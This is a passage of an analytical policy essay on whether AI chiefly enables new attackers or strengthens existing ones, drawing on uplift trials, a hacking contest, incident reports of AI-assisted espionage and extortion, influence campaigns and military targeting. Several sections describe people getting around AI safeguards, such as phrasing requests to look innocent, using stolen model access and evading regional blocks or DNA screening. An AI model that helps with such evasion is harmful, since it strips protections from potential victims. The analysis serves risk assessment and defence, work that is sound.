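It is unclear by how much, because the test had become too easy for the models. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, the longest took 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. In a separate test, a later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. Nobody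 was defending those networks, so the results don't show how the model would fare against a real target with defenders.

An analyst can use the time horizon to estimate what each group would gain, although it doesn't measure uplift for either. Suppose a model reliably finishes tasks that take an expert ten hours. A novice who could never have done such a task can now get it done, which is enablement. An expert saves ten hours per task, so a state agency with a thousand such tasks saves 10,000 hours of expert labor, about five years of one person's work.

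### Hack The Box's contest

In November 2025, larger numbers of skilled people competed in a three-day hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box. Teams attempted 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that directed AI agents with 958 teams that worked without AI.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to teams without | Speed advantage with AI |
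|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

According to the company, AI made elite teams much faster but not much more capable. The success curve would lead us to expect this, because the best teams could already solve nearly all the challenges (the top team without AI solved all 36, and the top AI team solved 32) and had little to gain except time. Elite teams therefore gained more than other teams in speed, but not in solve rate.

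The speed figures for weaker teams are less certain. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5 percent slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that, across all teams that solved anything, those with AI were slightly slower on average. The 43 percent advantage in the table comes from median times, so it could be consistent with the slower average if most AI teams were quick and a few took very long.

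A more serious problem is that teams chose whether to enter with AI rather than being assigned at random, and those that had already built a working hacking agent may have been unusually skilled. Hack The Box also grouped teams by their results in this contest, not by their prior skill. A mediocre team with an excellent agent would therefore count as elite, and its speed would appear in the table as an advantage AI gives to elite teams. The top 5 percent of the AI teams also consists of only six teams.

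The contest therefore can't establish that skilled hackers gain more, and RAND's randomized trial found no sign that they do. A better test would be a crossover, in which each team solves half of the challenges with AI and half without. This would be easy to add to a future contest.

### Raising the ceiling

Trials compare people on tasks that somebody can already do, so they can't show whether AI would let the best specialists do something that nobody could do before, such as design a pathogen worse than any in nature. The evidence on that comes from biological research.

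In September 2025 scientists reported using Evo 2, an AI model that the Arc Institute in the United States trained on the genomes of many kinds of organism, to design complete genomes for new bacteriophages. They built the viruses, and a good number worked. According to Moulange's account to 80,000 Hours, the most unusual differed by about 7 percent from any known virus, and some performed better than the best natural ones. The team consisted of experts with a well-equipped laboratory, and the viruses can't infect people. The result shows that AI can improve on nature for one small and well-studied kind of virus, but not that it can do the same for a virus that causes disease in humans, which has to get past a far more complicated immune system.

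In another study, researchers at Microsoft tested the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. They used freely available design tools to alter a known toxin, and some of the altered versions got past the screening. For legal and ethical reasons they did not make these versions, so the only evidence that they would still work comes from software predictions. Changing one toxin without ruining it is also much easier than changing a whole virus. Even so, the study supports Sandbrink's expectation that skilled users could get around screening based on lists of known threats.

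General models are becoming good at some of this work too. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to develop gene therapies, gave Anthropic's models the same RNA design problem it had given to 57 people with strong backgrounds in both biology and machine learning, who had two to three hours to work on it. Mythos 5.1 did better on average than three-quarters of them at designing sequences and better than 90 percent at predicting how well a sequence would function. The problem is harmless and much simpler than designing a virus, so Anthropic treats a high score as an early sign of design ability, not proof of it.

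These results matter most to actors who can build and test what AI designs. A lone specialist with a hundred promising sequences may be able to test a few, while a state laboratory can test them all and use the results in the next round of designs. Moulange worries that AI could help even a country like Russia make something worse than anyone has seen.

### What no trial can show about states

Researchers can't run a controlled trial on states, because they can't recruit weapons programs and give AI to only some of them. A government could run trials with its own cleared scientists, but it would probably keep the results secret, as it does most of what it knows about the baseline. Outsiders therefore don't know what existing programs can make, where they have failed or what their leaders would do with a better weapon, so they can't fill in the risk formula for states. Jeff Alstott, formerly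 of RAND, told a US Senate committee that classified records contain evidence of interest in the strategic use of biological weapons, as Moulange pointed out to 80,000 Hours. The public can't judge how strong that evidence is.

Even a trial with access to the right people could miss the main effect. States can usually hire the knowledge they need, so AI mostly offers them cheap labor. If an intelligence service has 100 analysts who each write five dossiers a week, and AI makes them ten times as fast, the service can produce 5,000 dossiers a week instead of 500. It might then be able to watch everyone in a city instead of a few hundred suspects. A trial that tested only whether each analyst could write a good dossier would find no uplift, because they all could before.

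To detect this kind of gain, researchers would have to measure how much work an organization gets done on a given budget and how many people it needs. Headcount matters because a smaller secret program is less likely to leak. Researchers could study ordinary research organizations in place of weapons programs, since a pharmaceutical company needs many of the same kinds of staff. But Moulange knows of no regular survey of how much AI helps leading scientists, even in legitimate work.

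## What recorded attacks and military use show

Researchers can't run trials on spy agencies or criminal gangs, but some of these groups leave traces when they use AI. AI companies publish reports on users they have banned, security firms investigate break-ins, and journalists report on wars. An analyst who has classified a threat as enablement or enhancement can check that classification against these records by asking who the actor was, whether they could have done the same thing before, and whether AI changed their skill, speed, scale or costs. A gain in skill usually points to enablement, and the other three usually point to enhancement. But lower costs can also enable new actors, for example when one person can now build what used to take a paid team.

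The hardest part of analyzing a real attack is finding out whether the actor could have carried it out without AI, because there is no control group. The analyst has to infer this from the actor's history, which is often unknown.

### Hackers and their agents

Anthropic's August 2025 report, which described the ransomware seller, also covered a hacker who used Claude Code for data theft and extortion. According to The Japan Times (2025), the scheme hit at least 17 organizations, including health care, emergency services and government bodies, with ransom demands from $75,000 to $500,000. Seventeen victims is a lot for one hacker, but either a beginner or a veteran could have reached that total with an AI agent. This hacker is therefore harder to classify than the seller, and will remain unclassified until someone learns what the hacker had done before.

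Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by itself, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. State hackers were breaking into foreign networks long before they had AI agents, so this group is an incumbent. The percentage measures AI's share of the work, not its uplift. If the group would otherwise have reached the same targets with ten people, AI saved those people's labor and made no difference to the victims. If those ten people then attacked 30 more organizations, AI doubled the number of targets.

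By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. Free software that reproduces much of the setup helped it spread. A lone French-speaking activist used this method to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist targeted 42 organizations and broke into at least 14, then built a site where visitors could search for people linked to a political movement. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access to AI models, so the activist paid nothing for the AI.

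Anthropic concluded that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between criminal groups and states. Its cases support a narrower conclusion, since the activist had about as many targets as some state groups, but they were political organizations and their suppliers. The Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild its malware targeted defense ministries, intelligence bodies and embassies, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority. None of the published cases involves a lone amateur doing the same. Anthropic also did not say what the activist could do before using Claude.

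Recorded attackers also include people with partial skill. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to a group probably based in Changsha, China, with at least two computing undergraduates among its members. One of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. The group targeted about 50 organizations, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. These students fit the mid-tier description well, and the case is consistent with Moulange's view that AI helps such people most.

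In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a shift from early experiments with AI to use on an industrial scale. The group had also found, for the first time, an attacker with a *zero-day exploit* (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about) that it believes AI helped to develop. Larsen (2026), who works on the Google team, writes in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that the attacker was a criminal. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the attacker planned to use the exploit widely and that Google may have prevented this by finding it first.

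The share of an attack that AI carried out is a poor guide to the damage. Anthropic found that a person had directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

### Who the British government expected to gain

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would help attackers unevenly. It sorted them into three groups. The top group was highly capable states. The middle group included other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organized crime. The bottom group included less skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and activists.

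The latest formal assessment, from the NCSC in May 2025, looks ahead to 2027. The NCSC expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would have the money, training data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models. The NCSC also expected AI to make intrusions more numerous and more damaging, mainly by improving existing techniques rather than creating new kinds of attack. According to a summary by the compliance company ISMS.online, novices would also gain from ready-made services that other criminals sell, and a fully automated advanced attack was unlikely before 2027.

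The forecast about existing techniques has held up. Anthropic found no entirely new methods in the hacking operations it described in September 2026, only much cheaper labor. So far, the forecast about states has been less accurate. According to ISMS.online's summary, zero-day exploits would come from skilled actors who can adapt AI models or build their own, but Google's first case involved a criminal, and the Changsha group relied on ordinary Claude models. The most capable states may still be far ahead, but they are also the most likely to run their own AI systems where no company can observe them.

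### Influence campaigns

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators ran a front organization in Latin America called the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

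They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI still placed the operation in Category 5 for impact, the first it has disrupted at that level. The campaign's reach is therefore weak evidence of how much AI contributed to it.

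The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. Antoniuk reported that OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The evidence also linked the Russian campaign to Politology, reportedly a successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group. The Russian campaign is therefore a case of AI strengthening an already capable actor, though probably only modestly.

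Influence campaigns seem to be limited by their ability to reach an audience rather than to produce text. OpenAI found that campaigns which got stories into established media reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Anthropic found much the same in nine operations it examined. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and hardly any real readers responded. In Bangladesh, one man with a small program produced at least 300 false stories, and Anthropic found no sign of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic did better by broadcasting daily through a radio station that the Wagner Group had set up in 2017.

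AI can therefore let a newcomer write as much as a state newsroom, but it doesn't give them the newsroom's audience. States and their proxies already have broadcasters, front organizations and contacts among editors through which to reach people. Even a large audience may not change its mind, and *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

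### Maven and the school in Minab

The American military is an incumbent because it could bomb Iran without AI. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, it used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Maven helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. AI apparently changed the speed and scale of the strikes, but an analyst can't calculate the uplift without knowing how many targets the same staff could have handled without Maven.

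One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and he told interviewers in June that a human makes the final decision.

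These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software can work as designed and still pass on an old database entry, and an officer can make the final decision with too little time to check that entry. AI may have proposed the school as a target, only sped up people's approval of targets, or made no difference. To tell which, an investigator would need to know who put the building on the list, how old the images were and how long the approving officer had. Until those facts are known, the analyst should record AI's part in the deaths as unknown.

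The case still matters for the risk formula, because the formula's harm term has to include mistakes. Suppose one strike in 500 hits the wrong building. That happens once every five days at 100 strikes a day and twice a day at 1,000, even if the software is just as accurate as the people it assists. If the faster pace also leaves less time for checking, the error rate will rise too.

### The cases by group

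The table also includes two cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective already known for large data thefts, used AI agents to steal from companies and then from their customers. A cell in northern Yemen that already had hardware and some expertise for a missile program used Claude in place of software engineers.

| Group | Case | Able to do it before? | What AI changed | Known result |
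|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Ransomware seller | Apparently not | Skill | Packages on sale, number sold unknown |
| Newcomer | North Korean IT workers | Not the programming | Skill | Jobs at foreign companies |
| Mid-tier | Changsha group | In part | Scale, probably skill | About 50 organizations targeted |
| Mid-tier | Yemeni missile cell | In part | Cost, probably skill | One rocket test, which apparently failed |
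| Unknown | Extortionist of August 2025 | Unknown | Speed and scale, perhaps skill | At least 17 organizations hit |
| Unknown | French-speaking activist | Unknown | Scale, perhaps skill | At least 14 organizations entered |
| Unknown | Criminal with a zero-day exploit | Unknown | Perhaps skill | Google may have prevented the attack |
| Incumbent | Chinese state-sponsored group | Yes | Speed and cost | About 30 organizations targeted |
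| Incumbent | Russian espionage group | Yes | Speed | More than 20 organizations targeted |
| Incumbent | ShinyHunters affiliates | Yes | Speed and scale | Data taken from about 200 customers of one company |
| Incumbent | Russian front in Latin America | Yes | Cost, slightly | False claims that drew official denials |
| Incumbent | Mali's intelligence service | Yes, on a smaller scale | Scale and cost | Platform covering 25 million SIM cards |
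| Incumbent | US military with Maven | Yes | Speed and scale | Over 1,000 targets in a day, AI's part at Minab unknown |

Incumbents fill six of the 13 rows and clear newcomers only two. These counts don't establish that AI mostly helps incumbents, because the three unknown cases could all be newcomers and companies did not choose the cases they published to be representative. When Aguirre and colleagues introduced their hacking trial, they called the distribution of risk among attackers a significant gap in knowledge, and incident reports have not filled it.

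### What the record leaves out

AI companies see only their own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warned that an attacker may use different models at different stages of an operation. Politology is a likely example. OpenAI linked it to the campaign in Latin America and Anthropic linked it to the radio operation in the Central African Republic, so each company may have seen one branch of the same organization. Google has a wider view because its security business, Mandiant, also investigates attacks from the victims' side. Mali's intelligence service runs a surveillance platform on its own machines, so nobody outside the service is likely to see how it uses the platform.

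Skilled actors are also better at hiding. Anthropic regards an open statement of harmful intent as a sign that the user is not very sophisticated, since more skilled users make each request look innocent. As a result, the record leaves out the most capable incumbents. It also leaves out ordinary criminals whom AI has made slightly faster, because Anthropic publishes its most notable and novel cases. An analyst therefore can't estimate each group's share of misuse by counting published cases.

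Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3 percent of them had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). But counting banned accounts doesn't solve the problem, because one person can use many accounts, as the man in Bangladesh did with 29.

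Attribution is uncertain even when a company has read the actor's messages. Anthropic found someone trying to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, but had only low confidence that this was a contractor for Chinese state security. AI makes attribution harder. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state, but Anthropic no longer considers that sign reliable. An analyst who still relies on it will mistake a newcomer with a good AI agent for an actor who was already capable, and so miss a case of AI enabling a new one.

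The record is thinnest in biology. Anthropic's five published cases all involve working scientists, several of them in state-supported programs, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, its filters limited a bird flu researcher to its weakest models, which Anthropic judged gave mostly clerical help. The cases are good evidence that trained scientists like these want American AI models badly enough to get around regional blocks, but they provide no evidence about what a novice could do.

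The absence of a known biological attack with AI is also weak evidence about AI's effect, because such attacks would be rare even if AI had made them much more likely. Righetti puts the yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15 percent without AI and about 1 percent with it. At those rates, the probability of three years without an epidemic is 99.6 percent and 97 percent, respectively. An analyst who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 49 percent after those three years. It would take roughly 350 years without an epidemic to make the lower rate 20 times as likely as the higher.

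## How the distinction changes the balance between attack and defense

How much harm AI adds also depends on what defenders do with it. The *offense-defense balance* is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, at equal effort. A defense can fail in two ways: weak attackers can try so often that one gets through, or a strong attacker can beat it outright. Whether AI favors offense has to be answered separately for each. The numbers below are illustrative.

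| Situation | Attempts | Share the defense stops | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 99% | 1% |
| AI enables newcomers | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| AI strengthens an incumbent | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The last two situations are about equally bad but need different fixes. The defense works as well as before against each attempt by a newcomer. Bringing the risk back to 1 percent would require either stopping 99.99 percent of attempts or discouraging most people from trying. The stronger incumbent is a single attacker, so the defense itself has to improve.

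The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If all the newcomers follow the same AI model's advice, one good countermeasure may stop most of them, and the 63 percent estimate is too high.

### Easy nukes and deterrence

Governments discourage attacks mainly by threatening to punish them, which works best on a few identifiable actors with something to lose. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers the opposite case. It proposes that at some level of technology, civilization almost certainly suffers devastation unless it changes how it governs itself. In its "easy nukes" thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a source of electricity, which governments can't realistically get rid of. According to a passage quoted in Hanson's commentary, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, factions might keep fighting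 until nobody could assemble another bomb from the ruins.

The argument depends on how many people have the capability. *How vulnerable is the world?* (Bostrom and van der Merwe, 2021) uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the fraction of people who would choose mass destruction out of hatred, revenge or delusion, or for extortion. At the one-in-a-million rate used earlier, 10 million people able to build the weapon would include about ten willing to use it. Threats of punishment won't deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

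This argument is strong for a weapon that really is that easy, but weaker for anything AI has done so far in biology. In Active Site's trial, most people failed with or without AI. Many would-be attackers also give up on a task that takes months.

Bostrom's paper also covers incumbents. Some new military technologies could give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. This danger can arise between just two governments, even if neither wants mass destruction, because each may attack out of fear that the other will. Better policing could help with easy nukes but would do little here, since the police work for the governments that hold the weapons. Those governments would need agreements with one another and ways to verify compliance.

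### When both sides invest more

AI could also give both sides more of what they already have. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modeled how ground invasions and cyberattacks change when attacker and defender both invest more. In both models, extra investment favors offense at low investment levels and defense at high ones.

In a ground war, a small army can't cover a long border, so a somewhat larger invading force can look for a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, few gaps remain. Software has a similar limit if the number of flaws is finite. In a simplified model, a program has ten serious flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same independent chance of finding any given one. The defender fixes the flaws it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

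| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 39% |
| 99% | 9% |

AI therefore hurts the defender if it raises both sides from 5 to 50 percent, but helps if it raises both to 99 percent. This gives some reason for long-term optimism about software, although new code keeps adding flaws. The argument is harder to apply to biology because people can't fix the human body the way they fix a program.

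The result assumes that both sides improve together. A defender who still finds only 5 percent of the flaws while the attacker finds 95 percent will almost certainly lose. The result also depends on whether the two sides find the same flaws. A newcomer usually relies on a public AI model, which the defender can run first, so many of the flaws the newcomer finds may already have a fix. A state with a private model and its own experts is more likely to find flaws that the defender's tools miss. Newcomers may therefore gain less against a careful defender than the table implies, and states may gain more.

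Some skeptics doubt that technology changes the balance much. Tabarrok pointed to a graph of deaths in conflict that has no apparent long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply, accepts that this hints at some kind of stability but objects that deaths don't measure the balance. A weapon can make attacking easy and still kill few people if its owners deter one another. The graph is also poor evidence about new actors, because organized armies did much of the killing in past wars.

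### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software offers the best current test of these theories, because AI has made flaws much easier to find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for 2026 by November 13. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150 by another count. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the new flaws to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

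If the share of flaws that are exploited holds steady while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, here from roughly 670 to 1,400. Researchers at the technology company Cisco found a smaller rise. According to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent, which implies that the exploited share fell by about a third. Both sets of figures suggest that attackers are exploiting more flaws than before, though still a tiny fraction of what researchers find.

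The share is a shaky measure. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, deliberately omits it because the total grew partly when more organizations gained the right to record flaws. It counted 57,883 new flaws in the first eight months of 2026, so about 40 percent of the year's total appeared in the ten weeks before mid-November, and attackers have had little time to use those. The figures also exclude flaws that spy agencies find and keep secret, so they are a better guide to attacks that use publicly known flaws than to what the most capable states can do.

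In July, a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was still helping people find flaws more than exploit them, and only about 1 percent of AI-discovered flaws had been exploited (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). By September, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

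Much of what people post as attack code doesn't work. VulnCheck's staff reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that AI-generated fakes now commonly follow the announcement of a prominent flaw. The most common reason for rejecting a code repository was that it contained no attack code. A count of postings would therefore exaggerate what newcomers can do, but the fakes still take up defenders' time because someone has to check them.

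Fixing flaws is a separate bottleneck, because AI that finds flaws faster doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a fix and users install it. In November, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported on VulnCheck's critical review of the flaws that Anthropic's AI models had found, including through Project Glasswing, the company's access program for selected defenders. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix. Some fixes may be missing from the record, and maintainers need time to respond to recent reports.

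Defenders differ greatly in how well they can do this. Before June 2026, Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month, by Cisco's count. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October, and attackers had already exploited only three of the September flaws and one of the October ones. Microsoft can pay engineers to sort through AI-generated reports and write the fixes. A volunteer who maintains a small program may receive the same kind of reports and have nobody to help. A small hospital must install other people's fixes on machines that its staff need all day.

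The answer to "does AI favor offense?" therefore depends on the defender as well as the attacker.

| Attackers | Large software firm | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers with public AI | Defense may gain, because the firm can run the same models first | Offense gains, because known flaws stay open |
| States with private AI | Unclear, and depends on which side finds more | Offense was already strong, so AI may mostly make attacks cheaper |

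Newcomers seem to add the most new danger for weak defenders. A capable state could probably break into a poorly defended hospital before AI, but the hospital may have relied on most other people not knowing how. Claims about who is likely to gain are judgments, because the public counts of attacks don't separate attackers or victims by type.

### The adaptation buffer

Weak defenders mostly need time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before a dangerous capability spreads widely an *adaptation buffer*. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee the capability or the leading models first have it, and ends when bad actors can readily get it.

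The idea relies on two opposite cost trends. Building the best AI model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly becomes cheaper. Toner notes that a task that once took a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Rules that track the largest clusters can therefore keep up with the most advanced models, but they can't permanently stop a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, from spreading. To do that, governments would have to monitor more and more people and machines, with less and less success.

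Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing the models and building in safeguards. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, the obvious precedent, took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, but inspectors could at least look for enriched uranium. AI has no comparable ingredient that stays scarce. Toner compares this to a bomb that needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

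Toner would use the buffer to prepare. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and help power companies and hospitals strengthen their computer systems. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case for reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread. Toner would also lengthen the buffer at both ends, by delaying the release of the most capable open models and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

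This plan works far better against newcomers than against incumbents. A newcomer has to wait until a capability becomes cheap or someone releases it. A state may build its own model, steal one or already have the capability, so defenders may get no buffer against it. Delay can even help incumbents, because until the capability spreads, they have it and most of their targets don't. This drawback isn't a decisive argument against delay for a capability such as making a pandemic virus, because it would be worse if almost anyone could get it.

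Defenders can also run out of time or waste it. If a hospital needs three years to replace its systems and the buffer lasts two, it is exposed for a year. If it doesn't start until the first attack, it gains nothing from the buffer. Toner acknowledges that AI may advance too fast for the plan to work, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

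### The cryptography findings of December 2026

We can test these arguments on a capability that only a few companies and governments have. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They told the US government before the announcement and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

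The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so users will have to move to different methods instead of patching a program. Available replacements include the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers and use different mathematics that the findings don't affect. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027.

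The NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American secrets, also asked AI companies to pause their AI cryptography research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The NSA is considering requiring security clearances for such research and a right to see important findings first, but Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules.

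#### If the findings stay with a few

Secrecy keeps the method from criminals and rival states for a while, but it also gives an advantage to any agency that learns of the method. A spy agency that has stored encrypted messages for years can read them once it can break the encryption, while a newcomer has no such archive. Nobody has shown that the NSA intends to use the findings this way. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

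Secrecy also leaves some defenders better informed than others. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other large companies backed the faster switch on the day of the NSA's warning. The head of Cloudflare, one of the eight, has said that the company received a briefing. Volunteers who maintain encryption software, and the small organizations that depend on it, have to work from public hints. Without knowing which methods are weak, a small organization can't easily tell what to replace first. Soghoian warns that a rushed switch could cost more than a planned one and take important systems offline.

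#### If the findings spread

Publishing a method for breaking a code would tell every defender what to replace, but it would also help attackers, though probably not all of them equally. If the method needs enormous computing power, rival states would gain first, and newcomers would gain little until someone reduced that requirement or sold the method as a service. If it needs little, newcomers could use it almost at once, and the organizations slowest to switch would suffer most. Outsiders don't know how much computing power the method needs, and that is a good reason to withhold the details for now.

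Withholding the details is easier to justify than pausing the research. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can too, even if the two companies did not find exactly the same ones. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

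The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a discovery that no one has made. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to decide how such work proceeds. A short pause could be worthwhile if AI companies used it to improve their security. But one of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers are pursuing the same problem, most of that lead could already be gone.

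Even the fastest companies may need until mid-2027 to finish switching encryption, so the buffer against a rival state could end before their systems are safe. The buffer against newcomers may last longer, especially if the attacks need a lot of computing power. Defenders need some of the paused research during that time, because learning how far the attacks can go helps them choose encryption strong enough to last.

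## How AI can strengthen those who already hold power

A spy agency that breaks a rival's encryption has gained a capability that researchers could in principle measure. A leader can gain power at home without any such capability. Suppose a president replaces 5,000 competent tax inspectors with software that does the job equally well. A trial comparing the two would find no uplift, but the president may still gain power, because some of the inspectors would have refused to harass political opponents and the software might not refuse.

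### Why uplift tests miss this threat

Uplift tests mostly measure whether AI supplies missing knowledge or skill, but the president was limited by needing other people's cooperation. Removing that need can matter a great deal even if AI adds no skill. Suppose a plot needs 100 officials, each with an independent 3 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent. Real officials influence one another, so one public refusal may set off others. A leader can also choose the most loyal people, which makes a large plot more likely to stay secret than the calculation implies.

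Power is also relative. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining it as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. If AI makes a government's lawyers ten times as productive, an uplift trial will show a very large effect. But it won't show whether the government has become more powerful, because that depends on whether its opponents' lawyers have the same AI.

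However, one party can lose control without another benefiting. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that several parties can lose control at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of the language model use that businesses bought through APIs in 2025, so a failure at one could disrupt many companies without benefiting anyone.

Incident reports also miss this threat, because the actor may not break any rules. It is usually legal for a president to cut staff, buy software and put an ally in charge of it. AI companies' misuse reports describe users who broke the companies' terms, so they won't include a government customer that uses an approved product in an approved way.

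### Three routes to a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways AI could help one person or a very small group seize control of a state. They are considering systems more broadly capable than people, so their argument is a forecast, with no recorded cases to support it.

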